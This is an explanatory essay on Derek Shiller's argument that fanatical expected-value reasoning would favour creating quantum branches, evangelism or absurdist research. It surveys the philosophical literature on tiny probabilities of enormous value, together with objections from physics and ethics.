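# Derek Shiller's "Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects"

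## Shiller's post and the case for fanaticism

*Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, by Derek Shiller, is an essay about how people who want to do good should treat very small chances of enormous results. Shiller posted it on 30 June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members (EAs) use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with limited resources. He has a doctorate in philosophy and has written on metaethics, consciousness and the philosophy of probability. He is a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes building tools for charitable donors. He was previously lead web developer at The Humane League, an animal charity, according to his Rethink Priorities staff profile, *Derek Shiller*.

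Shiller begins with fanaticism, the philosophers' term for the view that a decision should take account of every possible outcome, however unlikely. The term doesn't imply zeal, and Shiller thinks the view is a sensible and straightforward way to build a theory of decision. He then argues that an effective altruist who holds it should drop the movement's usual causes and work on one of three things: setting off quantum events that might split the universe into more branches, converting people to a religion that might save them from hell, or searching for even stranger ways to produce vast amounts of value. He finds this unreasonable, so he concludes that expected value should not always settle what people do, and that they should ignore at least some small probabilities. The "should" in his title therefore applies only to people who accept fanaticism. In the comments under the post, he wrote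 that he had no wish to work on such projects or to feel that he ought to.

### Expected value and fanaticism

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The decision theorist Petra Kosonen gives a simple example in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A will save one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of giving to B is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 10 lives, compared with 1 life for A. Anyone who maximises expected value gives to B, and many people would agree. But the expected value would also be 10 lives if B had a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, or one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 people, and far fewer people would agree with choosing B in that last case.

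Fanaticism generalises that last choice. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it with two lotteries:

- Risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- Safe: value v with probability 1.

Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite v, however large, there is some finite V big enough to make Risky better than Safe. For a person who maximises expected value, Risky is better whenever V is greater than v/ε. If v is one life and ε is one in a trillion, any V above a trillion lives is enough.

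Shiller gives nearly the same definition in his first footnote: for any wager with a finite cost and some chance of success, a fanatic holds that there is "a possible reward value for winning that makes it rational to accept". Wilkinson's definition is about which lottery is better and Shiller's is about which it is rational to take, but the difference matters little to the post. Shiller allows that there are several ways to be a fanatic and assumes that EA fanatics roughly maximise expected value. One commenter asked whether he meant people who trust quick back-of-the-envelope calculations, which tend to overrate long shots. He meant instead people who rely on their considered judgement of the probabilities and values, after correcting for any known bias in such calculations.

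Expected value leads to fanaticism only if value can grow without limit. Totalism allows this, because it holds that an outcome's value is the total value of the lives it contains, so another happy life always adds as much as the last. Wilkinson assumes totalism for most of his paper, though he thinks almost any plausible theory of value gives similar results combined with expected value. Shiller notes that a ceiling on value would prevent expected value from leading to fanaticism, but says such a ceiling would be strange for moral value.

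Wilkinson's leading example is a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first hands out bednets against malaria, and you are certain that your money will let it prevent one more death. (In 2019, the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of roughly that much benefit at $1,690.) The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, people in the distant future might use positronium to run blissful human minds indefinitely. The universe probably doesn't have that structure, but there is a tiny probability that your donation would bring about infinitely many blissful lives that would not otherwise exist.

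On expected value theory, you should fund the research however small its probability of success, as long as it is above zero. Wilkinson sets the probability at 1 in 10^100, and 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. You would then let someone die, almost certainly for nothing. The verdict would be the same if $2,000 spent on bednets saved a billion people instead of one. The argument doesn't depend on an infinite payoff either. Fanaticism implies that some finite number of blissful lives at those odds is better than one life saved for sure. Infinitely many at the same odds must be better still, so anyone who rejects the verdict in Dyson's Wager must also reject fanaticism.

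Wilkinson admits that his intuition goes against this, but he doubts that it is worth much, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. These are plainly errors, but it is less clear how much they count against the intuition about Dyson's Wager. Rounding 1% down to zero is a far cruder mistake than rounding down 1 in 10^100, if the latter is a mistake at all.

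The stronger part of the case is a set of arguments that do not assume expected value theory. Until recently, the few philosophers who accepted fanatical verdicts did so mostly because the verdicts follow from that theory, so one could easily avoid them by giving up the theory. The newer arguments start from much weaker principles and are meant to show that giving up the theory is not enough.

### The devil's offers

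*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) opens with a thought experiment in which you are on your deathbed. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise kills you at once. You accept, and he keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

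| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 1 in 10^21 |

You die that night. Yet it is hard to say which trade you should have refused. Each one multiplied your expected number of happy years by 9.99, and even someone who has never heard of expected value would probably think ten times the life worth an extra 0.1% risk. Kosonen points out that you could have stopped at ten billion years with a better than 99% chance of getting them. That is sound advice, but to justify it you need a reason why the eleventh trade was worse than the tenth, and the eleventh looks just like the others.

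Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story by showing that every theory of how good uncertain prospects are must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness, as they use the term, is nearly the same view as fanaticism. On a reckless theory, any sure payoff is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. On a timid theory, however strictly one defines "slight", there are cases in which a slight drop in a payoff's probability outweighs any increase in its size. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

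The proof follows the same steps as the story of the devil. It starts with a guaranteed payoff. If timidity is false, there is always a better prospect with a slightly lower probability and a big enough payoff. Repeating this step a finite number of times brings the probability down to any level above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The proof doesn't depend on the story's numbers or on the payoffs being years of life. Beckstead and Thomas add that probability is especially suited to this kind of argument, because there is no natural line between high and low probabilities at which a person might refuse to go further.

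They mostly set non-transitivity aside, as does most of this literature. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, take it seriously, but it would mean that 50,000 improvements can leave you no better off than when you started. That leaves timidity as the main alternative to fanaticism.

Timidity may even seem wise when only one's own life is at stake. A person might say that after the first few billion years, more years add little. It is much harder to say this about other people's lives. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, Francis has each ticket save ten times as many people instead of making one life ten times longer. Each new ticket then looks clearly better morally than the last, however many came before, because the ten-billionth person saved presumably has as much to lose as the first.

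Another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases is a stronger challenge to the timid. Suppose that a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. A timid theorist might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, would be no better. Now suppose the mechanism is changed so that it saves 10,000 people when it works, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This is surely an improvement, since the mechanism would almost always save ten times as many people, and at worst one fewer. A second change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. If every change was an improvement, the timid theorist was wrong. The case is persuasive because no single change gives up a good chance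 of saving many people. At worst, each change means one more death, and only in the unlikely event that the mechanism is set off and then fails.

### Wilkinson's arguments

Wilkinson also uses a version of the devil's argument, but he thinks an opponent could reject it and accept having to deny that a large enough payoff can always make up for a small loss of probability. He intends his other arguments to be harder to dismiss.

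One of them is a dilemma. Suppose you reject fanaticism and hold that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for sure. You might still think that some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for sure. If so, you have to reverse your ranking when the prize and the number of lives saved for sure are both multiplied by 1,000, although the two choices have the same structure. Wilkinson finds this absurd for moral value. The thousandth dollar can matter less than the first because dollars are only a means to something else, but a unit of moral value is worth the same however many units came before it.

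The alternative is to hold that no prize at one in a trillion beats even a trivial sure good. If the probability is then raised from one in a trillion towards certainty in arbitrarily small steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of ever better gambles would lead from the sure good to the long shot, as it did with the devil. The gap between the two probabilities can be far too small to measure and still outweigh the difference between a barely noticeable good and an astronomical one. Theories that put a ceiling on utility, the quantity whose expectation a person maximises, change their rankings with scale. Theories that ignore probabilities below a threshold can avoid this, but they are extremely sensitive to small differences in probability. One might object that fanatics are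 sensitive too, since their choices can depend entirely on whether a probability is zero or just above it. Wilkinson replies that the step from impossible to possible is a difference in kind. That seems right in theory, but it is little help to someone who cannot tell which far-fetched ideas are impossible.

The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics, where philosophers first raised it against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether having a child is good depends on whether the child would raise or lower the average across all of history, so prospective parents would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson shows that opponents of fanaticism have a similar problem. The problem is just as bad if they put a ceiling on utility, because what happened in Egypt then determines how close the world already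 is to the ceiling, and so whether a gamble today is worth taking. Other ways of rejecting fanaticism make the ranking of options depend on how uncertain you are about Egypt, even though you can't change what happened there.

An example adapted from one of Kosonen's shows how uncertainty could matter. Say there is a 2% chance that Egypt contained no happy lives, and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. You can add one happy life today for sure, or take a gamble that adds 99 lives if Egypt had none and otherwise adds nothing. With the sure thing, there is a 2% chance that the total number of happy lives in history is 1, and a 1% chance of each total from 2 to 99. With the gamble, there is a 1% chance of each total from 1 to 98, and a 2% chance of 99. The only difference is that the gamble moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 99, so nobody who cares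 about the total could prefer the sure thing. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Even most critics of expected value theory accept this principle. The same construction works when the gamble has a one in a trillion chance of paying off, given a wide enough spread of possibilities for Egypt.

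In this example the gamble pays out exactly when Egypt had no happy lives, which is a suspicious coincidence. In Wilkinson's own version, however, the gamble is independent of what happened in Egypt, and the uncertainty about Egypt follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. If the curve is wide enough, the gamble plus Egypt again dominates the sure thing plus Egypt. Wilkinson concedes that a person may know enough history to rule out such a curve for Egypt, but uncertainty about the rest of the universe might have the same effect. He cites Christian Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has about the right shape, at least for gambles with odds of one in a billion or better. If so, people who reject fanaticism would still have to accept many gambles that look fanatical.

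The Indology objection adds that you could resolve your uncertainty. Wilkinson moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age, about which archaeologists still have a great deal to learn. If you reject fanaticism, you think some gamble is no better than some sure thing. But because you are uncertain about the Indus Valley, stochastic dominance forces you to rank the gamble higher. You could spend years on excavations and learn exactly how much value that civilisation contained. Whatever the amount, it would be the same for both options, so you would go back to thinking the gamble no better. You know this before you dig, yet you must favour the gamble until you have dug. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism itself, and it is his favourite argument.

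The Indology objection is also the most open to challenge. It relies on a principle of reflection: if, no matter what you learned, one option would not be better than another, then it is not better now. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic therefore cannot hold both, but the objection needs both. Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is wrong, and he shows that restricted versions of the principles can still support it. His proof does not affect the devil's offers or the dilemma about scale, because neither uses the reflection principle.

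Shiller cites these papers, along with others by Yoaav Isaacs, Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, but does not try to refute the arguments for fanaticism. He told a commenter that he was "not going to win a fight about the rationality of fanaticism" with Isaacs or Wilkinson. He focuses on what fanatics would have to do. Philosophers have traditionally attacked fanaticism with the St Petersburg game, an imaginary series of coin tosses with endlessly increasing prizes and an infinite expected value. Shiller finds his three projects more convincing as objections, because they do not depend on an infinite structure of payoffs and people could start on them.

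## The first project: creating quantum branches

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of an experiment is. For example, it gives the probability that a photon will pass through a polarised lens. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, the photon passes through in one branch of the world and the lens stops it in another. Anyone who checks the result has a successor in each branch.

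Shiller's first project relies on a simple version of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every quantum event splits the universe into two complete universes, each worth about as much as the original would have been. The two will differ, perhaps greatly after a while, but on average a split should roughly double the value of everything that happens later. Quantum events happen all the time on their own, but people can also trigger them deliberately, and so might double the value of the future again and again.

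### Schwitzgebel's sunglasses

Shiller refers readers to an earlier blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses* (2018). The post starts from the physicist Bryce DeWitt's picture of a universe that constantly splits into more than 10^100 slightly different copies. If a world with positive value V splits into two worlds each worth about V, and the values of worlds add up, the total is now about 2V. Schwitzgebel gives two replies to the objection that a duplicate adds nothing. The two worlds aren't exact duplicates, and they may drift further apart. Running a good world a second time after the first had ended would also seem to add value, and he doesn't see why running both at once should be very different.

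Schwitzgebel's example uses a pair of polarised sunglasses. Perhaps 10^18 more photons per second would hit the lenses on a sunny beach than in a drawer. If each photon has its own quantum chance of getting through, each one doubles the number of worlds, because it splits every world that the earlier photons produced. One second on the beach would therefore create about 2^(10^18) worlds, a number with roughly 300 quadrillion digits. Even someone with only 0.001% credence that worlds split might do far more expected good by going to the beach than by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. Schwitzgebel felt so bad about making this argument that he donated to Oxfam.

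### Shiller's sum

Shiller needs far fewer splits. He thinks the simple version is almost certainly false but deserves a probability of at least one in a quintillion, or 10^-18. He gets this figure by multiplying three chances of one in a million:

- that the many-worlds interpretation is true;
- that the simple version is true, if many-worlds is;
- that value effectively doubles when a universe divides, if the simple version is true.

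The expected gain is p × (2^n − 1) × V, where p is this combined probability, V is the value of the world's future and n is the number of extra splits.

| Extra splits | Value multiplied by | Expected gain when p is 10^-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10^-15 × V |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 1.15 × V |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 1.27 × 10^12 × V |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 10^283 × V |

About 60 splits are enough to offset the tiny probability and make the project worth slightly more in expectation than creating a second world for certain. At the rate of Schwitzgebel's sunglasses, 60 photons would take less than a ten-quadrillionth of a second.

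A lower probability makes little difference. Shiller invites sceptics to add a couple of hundred zeros to his one-in-a-quintillion odds. With 200 more zeros, a thousand splits still have an expected gain of about 10^83 times the value of the world, and the number needed to break even rises only from 60 to 725. If the hypothesis is a thousand times less likely, the fanatic needs only about ten more splits. Shiller also argues against stopping to check the numbers, because at best you spend a few hours finding out that the project isn't worthwhile, and at worst you miss a chance to multiply all the value on Earth.

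Shiller's first factor, a one-in-a-million credence in many-worlds, is very low by the standards of many people who work on the subject. The physicist Sean Carroll usually puts his credence at 90% or 95%. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that many-worlds is the only way to understand current physics, though in a podcast interview, *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he called it a respected minority position among philosophers of physics. Changing only the first factor, to 0.9, would raise Shiller's total to about 10^-12. But supporters of many-worlds mostly reject the simple version, so the second and third factors may need to be much lower than Shiller's estimates.

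The sum also depends on the world being good. Shiller points out that every split at least doubles the number of pigs in gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows. If such suffering outweighs everything good, V is negative, a thousand extra splits do an expected 10^283 worlds' worth of harm, and the fanatic should try to prevent splits instead. A fanatic would therefore have to judge whether the future is good or bad on balance before starting, and the harm from a mistake would be as great as the benefit the project could have had.

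### Branch weight

In quantum mechanics, branches can have different weights, whereas the simple version treats them all equally. The weights of all the branches add up to one. According to the Born rule, the standard rule for predicting quantum experiments, the probability of a result equals the total weight of the branches in which it happens. For example, a lens that passes half of all photons produces two branches of weight 0.5, and one that passes nine in ten produces branches of weight 0.9 and 0.1.

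If a branch's value is proportional to its weight, splitting adds no value. A world worth V becomes two branches that contribute 0.5V each, or 0.9V and 0.1V, and the total is still V after any number of splits. Schwitzgebel anticipated this objection and replied that our own world would then be losing value by orders of magnitude every second, which seemed to him no less bizarre than doubling. But only the share of a single branch shrinks, and the value of every option open to people in that branch shrinks by the same factor, so the options compare as they did before. Wallace made a similar point to Wiblin and Harris about the idea that total utility grows as the world branches. He said that changing the scale on which we measure happiness doesn't create more of it.

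In the comments under the post, Schwitzgebel debated the point with two people he addresses only as Carl and Paul. Carl said that our memories and technology fit the Born rule and don't fit a rule that counts every branch equally. This is strong evidence against equal counting if "counts equally" means "is equally likely to be ours". Suppose a device gives one of two results with weight 0.9, and each run produces one branch for each result. After a hundred runs, most of the branches contain about fifty of each result, but experimenters see about ninety of one and ten of the other. The Born rule makes a typical record of that kind about 10^16 times more likely than equal counting does. Two thousand runs would provide enough evidence to cancel a factor of 2^1000.

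Schwitzgebel accepted the Born rule but thought it was a side issue, because it determines how to weigh branches against one another, not whether it is good to create them. Carl answered with an example in which a world splits into A and B, with equal weights, and B then splits equally into C and D. By the Born rule, happiness in A should matter twice as much as happiness in C or in D. If C and D are each worth as much as B was, A must now be worth twice as much as before, although nothing has happened in A. Schwitzgebel replied that somebody in B would have done an immensely valuable thing by creating a world, but nobody's happiness in A would have doubled. He said that a person who values each new world at $10 might spend everything on making them, but he could not see how anyone could trick that person into a set of bets that was bound to lose.

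Paul objected that a split replaces one world with two whose weights add up to the weight of the old one, so why should their value add up to more? Schwitzgebel agreed that weight matters when you choose between future branches. But if you learned that something very improbable had just happened, you would hardly conclude that your world was now worth much less.

That last reply seems right about how a world looks from inside, but it doesn't show that splitting adds value. Someone who weights value by branch can agree that the people in a low-weight branch are as happy as anyone else, and still count their happiness for less in the total. The disagreement is about ethics as much as physics. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) gives Schwitzgebel's side some support by arguing that choices in a branching world affect a whole group of future people, one's successors in all the branches.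 Group welfare raises questions of distributive justice that a weighted average may not settle. But someone could reject the average without accepting that two branches have twice the value of one. Shiller calls it plausible, but not obvious, that we should value separate branches as we would separate situations in one world.

### Whether people can cause extra splits

Even if the simple version is true, the project would be useless if the world splits equally often whatever anyone does. Schwitzgebel called this possibility "Conservation of Splitting" and saw no reason to believe it, because people can run more quantum experiments or fewer. His own example is not the best one, though, because a photon that misses the sunglasses will probably hit sand or a towel and interact with the atoms there. Paul thought the amount of splitting was probably constant on any sensible version of world-splitting.

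Branches form mainly through decoherence, the process by which air, light and other surroundings disturb an object until its possible states stop interfering with one another. This doesn't require a laboratory. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, concludes that at ordinary temperatures branching is "enormous, rapid, and ubiquitous". In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, one suggestion for inducing more branching was to turn on a neon light. Wallace thought that random events all over the universe cause far more branching than people could add.

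The swamping objection is weaker than it looks. If N splits would have happened anyway and someone adds n more, the number of worlds rises from 2^N to 2^(N+n), which is 2^n times as many however large N is. This reply fails only if the extra splits replace others, so that the total stays the same. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) mentions that people might influence branching by producing entropy faster. If that works, lighting a fire may create branches as effectively as running a physics experiment.

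Wallace also pointed out that a split spreads no faster than light, so it doesn't double the whole universe at once. A split that begins on Earth would take about two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. But the effects of people's actions can't spread faster than light either, so the split still covers everything they could affect afterwards.

A commenter on Shiller's post objected that decisions are quantum events too. For every branch in which you decide to create more branches, there would be one in which you decide not to, and the sum over all of them would never change. But Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that the brain doesn't seem to be a randomising device, and that a decision made for reasons isn't a matter of chance in the way a mutation from a cosmic ray is. If he is right, a person with good reason to create branches will do so in nearly all the branches where they exist.

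### Whether there is a number to double

DeWitt's worlds are finite in number and keep multiplying, but other physicists who accept many-worlds describe it differently. According to *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015), David Deutsch suggested in 1985 that there are infinitely many universes at all times. On his view, a measurement sorts these universes into groups whose sizes match the probabilities of the results, without creating new ones. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who also denies that the number of universes grows exponentially. Vinding concludes that the other worlds already existed and only diverge. Schwitzgebel anticipated this objection and answered that these are no longer theories of splitting. He is right, but they are still many-worlds theories,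 and Shiller's second one-in-a-million estimate has to exclude them.

Wallace goes further and denies that there is even an approximate fact about how many branches exist. The number depends on how finely one describes the world. One description might yield 100 branches and a more detailed one 10,000, and no level of detail is the correct one. Using ratios instead of counts doesn't help, because there is no reason to expect the proportions to stay even roughly the same as the description becomes finer. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, he compared the question to asking how many clouds are in the sky. Some answers are clearly wrong, and he put the number of worlds at 10^(10^20) or more, but there is no exact figure. He thinks it may also be indeterminate whether worlds split or were separate from the start. *One world versus many* (2009), an attack on the many-worlds view, also finds "no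 known natural way of characterising and counting branches". If Wallace is right, "twice as many branches" has no definite meaning, so Shiller's calculation cannot rely on doubling their number.

Ordinary branch counting fails because the number of branches with each result depends on the details of the apparatus and hardly at all on the state it measures. A result with a minute weight can have as many branches as one that is nearly certain. Saunders thinks a different kind of counting can work. He divides the possible histories into pieces of equal amplitude, the quantity whose square gives the weight, and counts the pieces. If each piece has a weight of one in a million, a result with weight 0.9 contains 900,000 pieces and one with weight 0.1 contains 100,000. The ratio is nine to one, as the Born rule requires, and it stays the same for smaller pieces. This gives meaning to the claim that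 some results happen in more branches than others, but it doesn't help the fanatic, because the total weight is always one and so splitting never changes the total number of pieces of a given size.

### How small the probability would have to be

When a commenter told Shiller that talk of doubling the pigs was probably confused, he asked how small the probability was that it wasn't. That probability would have to be tiny to counteract so much value. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that the simple version is very unlikely. Branch weight, constant splitting and Wallace's view of counting could all be mistaken, and a fanatic can make up for further doubt with more splits. The experimental evidence for the Born rule doesn't settle the matter, because it is finite and the number of possible splits has no obvious limit. It also doesn't bear directly on Schwitzgebel's view that weight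 governs what we should expect but not how much a world is worth. Schwitzgebel told Carroll that he more or less forgets about a possibility once his credence in it is down to 10^-30, but Shiller's 10^-18 is far above that.

The reply is much less effective against the problem of infinity. If a probability of 10^-18 is enough to matter, so is the probability that infinitely many valuable branches already exist. The expected value is then infinite whether or not anyone sets off another split, so Shiller's calculation can't be used to rank the two options. The same commenter argued that a fanatic should compare the simple version with other many-worlds pictures that contain as much or more, rather than with a world that has no branches. He was unsure how to do this, since the pictures differ even on what it means to exist.

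Shiller answered that he was only asking people to compare the pictures as accounts of the actual world. Everyone knows how good it is to suck on a lollipop, and it is exactly that good whichever physics is true. The fanatic can therefore use it as a common unit for comparing value across theories, though it doesn't help rank two infinite totals. Shiller allowed that fanaticism might have no strange consequences here, because people are probably producing infinite value already.

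Carl Shulman accused him of considering vast consequences for some acts and not others, and he had also asked Shulman whether there was a more probable way to generate as much value. Shulman suggested new "baby universes", which he thought made a better version of the story than counting branches equally. He added that we might instead belong to a set of parallel universes that never split, and that this set might be as large as the infinite limit of the fastest splitting process.

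## Religious conversion, absurdist research and the choice among long shots

### Evangelism

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because belief might decide where they spend eternity. Shiller's second project applies Pascal's wager to charity. By this reasoning, people who want to help others should try to get as many of them as possible into heaven and out of hell.

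Shiller doesn't find any religion that promises eternal reward or punishment for earthly conduct especially plausible. But such religions are coherent, and every major one has some extremely intelligent believers, so he thinks it would be overconfident to give them no chance. He can see a case for a probability as high as one in a trillion. If the afterlife is infinite, saving one soul would be worth more than all the secular good anyone has ever done.

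The fanatic first has to choose a religion. Shiller suggests comparing how implausible each one is, how much it promises and how clear its path to heaven is. But a convert to one faith may earn infinite punishment according to another. Suppose faith A has a ten in a trillion chance of being true, and faith B, under which A's converts go to hell, has a nine in a trillion chance. If hell is as bad as heaven is good, B cancels nine-tenths of the expected value of preaching A, and the rest is still enormous. It would disappear only if the two probabilities were exactly equal. But nobody can tell ten in a trillion from nine in a trillion, and a fanatic who got them the wrong way round would do enormous expected harm.

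Infinite rewards also make options hard to compare, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward gives an infinite expected value. A lifetime of missionary work might have a 1% chance of saving somebody, and an evening of television might have one chance in 10^100 of doing the same, but by this calculation they are equally good. If an infinitely bad hell is also possible, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

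Shiller gets around this by replacing the infinite values with very large finite ones. Say there is one chance in a trillion that a religion is true and, if it is, a 1% chance that a year of preaching gets one more person into heaven. If heaven is worth 10^20 ordinary lives, the year has an expected value of a million lives. If heaven is worth only 10^10 lives, the year is worth a ten-thousandth of a life. Neither figure comes from the religion's teachings, so they don't settle which one to use. But a fanatic who gave the larger figure even a 1% chance of being right would still expect to save the equivalent of 10,000 lives.

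### Ranking infinite rewards

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) keeps infinite values and compares them using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is defined by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... defines the one he calls ω. Ord values an endless stream of benefits at the hyperreal defined by its running totals. One unit of happiness a year for ever has the totals 1, 2, 3, ..., so it is worth ω. Two units a year are worth 2ω. If the first stream starts a year late, it is worth ω − 1.

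Under this method, if heaven is worth kω and has probability p, Pascal's wager is worth pkω. A 2% chance of heaven is therefore twice as good as a 1% chance. The method also extends to rival religions. If conversion also carries a probability q of a hell worth −hω, it is worth (pk − qh)ω in total, and the sign depends only on the ordinary numbers p, k, q and h.

This supports the evangelist's argument, because pkω is greater than every finite number however small p is. But it requires giving up continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be as good as B. No such gamble exists if A is heaven, B is one life saved and C is nothing, because any ordinary probability of heaven is better than the life saved. Ord thinks it reasonable either to drop the axiom or to allow infinitely small probabilities.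 The second option would let a sceptic resist the argument, since a probability of 1/ω would make heaven's expected value just k. But the sceptic would have to be infinitely more confident that the religion is false than that a given lottery ticket will lose.

Ord's method also makes the choice of religion stranger. If heaven gets one unit happier every year, its value is 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., or ω(ω + 1)/2, which is infinitely greater than the value of any heaven whose happiness stays constant. Even one chance in 10^100 of the improving heaven is better than a guaranteed place in a constant one. A fanatic would therefore have to seek the doctrine with the fastest-improving paradise and consider its plausibility only to break ties. An afterlife that alternates between ever-growing bliss and torment could have the value 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., which is positive on some versions of the hyperreals and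 negative on others. Ord also admits that he has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit.

### Absurdist research

Branching and evangelism would both be easy ways to do enormous good if the right far-fetched theory were true. Shiller remarks that if the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards was right about God, it is much easier to save a few people from damnation than to solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even stranger theories might offer ways to do more good. Shiller knew of nobody looking for ways to produce huge amounts of value at odds far below one in a trillion. Researchers mostly study what the evidence supports and pay little attention to what it merely fails to rule out. His third project, absurdist research, would look for valuable long shots among these neglected possibilities.

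Suppose there is one chance in a quintillion that the search finds a proposal, and one chance in a quintillion that the proposal works, for a combined probability of 10^-36. If the proposal would let people double the value of the universe repeatedly, about 120 doublings would make up for those odds, compared with 60 for branching. Shiller is fairly optimistic about finding something, because there are many possibilities that no one has considered. Creating new universes, for example, might be worth vastly more than any current charitable project.

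Shiller leans towards absurdist research over branching and preaching. He doesn't say exactly why, but the search is neglected, and a fanatic who found nothing better could still go back to the other two. This is in tension with his argument against pausing to check the branching calculation, since a research programme is also a long pause.

A bigger difficulty is that, as Shiller says, people have no good way to tell a one-in-a-trillion hypothesis from a one-in-10^100 hypothesis, or to know when the reasons for and against an action exactly balance. An absurdist researcher would need to do both, or the search would produce a long list of proposals with no way to choose which to fund.

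Shiller ranks Wilkinson's positronium research below all three projects, though he isn't sure Wilkinson meant it seriously. Even if positronium computers are possible, he thinks it may be better to create many quantum branches and expect people in some of them to work out how to build the computers. If one success would produce infinitely many blissful lives, a second adds no value under ordinary arithmetic, but extra branches would still make at least one success more likely. Under Ord's arithmetic, ten successes are worth ten times as much as one.

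### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman doubted that a fanatic would choose any of these projects, because acts that Shiller didn't highlight could have vast consequences too. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of you, even eating an apple has infinite consequences, at least on decision theories that account for all your copies choosing as you do. So the case for preaching has to show that it's a better bet than the alternatives, not just that it might have a cosmic effect. Shulman thought that any plan with an extremely foolish step would lose to a less foolish plan.

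If perpetual motion, baby universes or computers beyond the limits of ordinary computation are possible, a stable and much more advanced civilisation has a far better chance of exploiting them. Shulman thought this route much more promising than giving in to religions despite heavy evidence against them. He compared Shiller's argument to a caricature of aid to the global poor, in which donors starve themselves by sending all their food to famine regions by FedEx. Concern for the poor can demand big sacrifices, but that one is a mistake even by the standard of helping the poor. Shulman accepted that a scale of value with no upper limit would still have implications that are weird, and terrible by the standards of other values, but he insisted that they would have to follow from the most sophisticated analysis.

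Shiller thought this sounded like a general criticism of Pascal's mugging that didn't fit his case, which is why he asked for a more likely way to produce as much value. He conceded that if absurdist research is promising, a fanatic might want humanity to spread through the stars so that it could pursue more long shots, though he found this a rather odd motivation for saving civilisation. He also wasn't sure that the research should wait, because people might be much more powerful now than later.

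Branching shows how that could be true. On the simple version, each split doubles everything that comes after it, including whatever later generations achieve. One extra split now is therefore worth as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 100%. Work on civilisation does better only if it leads later people to make more extra splits than the same effort could make today. It probably could, since a civilisation spread across many stars could run experiments on a far larger scale, and even a small chance of many more doublings outweighs a few certain ones. Shulman's advice therefore looks better even if the simple version is true.

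Other people who take long shots seriously also see little need for missionary work. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a defence of expected utility theory, rejects Pascal's wager because affirming a major religion is probably not the best way to bring about infinite value. It adds that taking the wager isn't crazy for people with different credences. *Why I'm a fanatic* recommends work on AI safety and on reducing other threats to humanity's survival. One commenter on it pointed out that preventing extinction may even get more people into heaven, because more people will be born.

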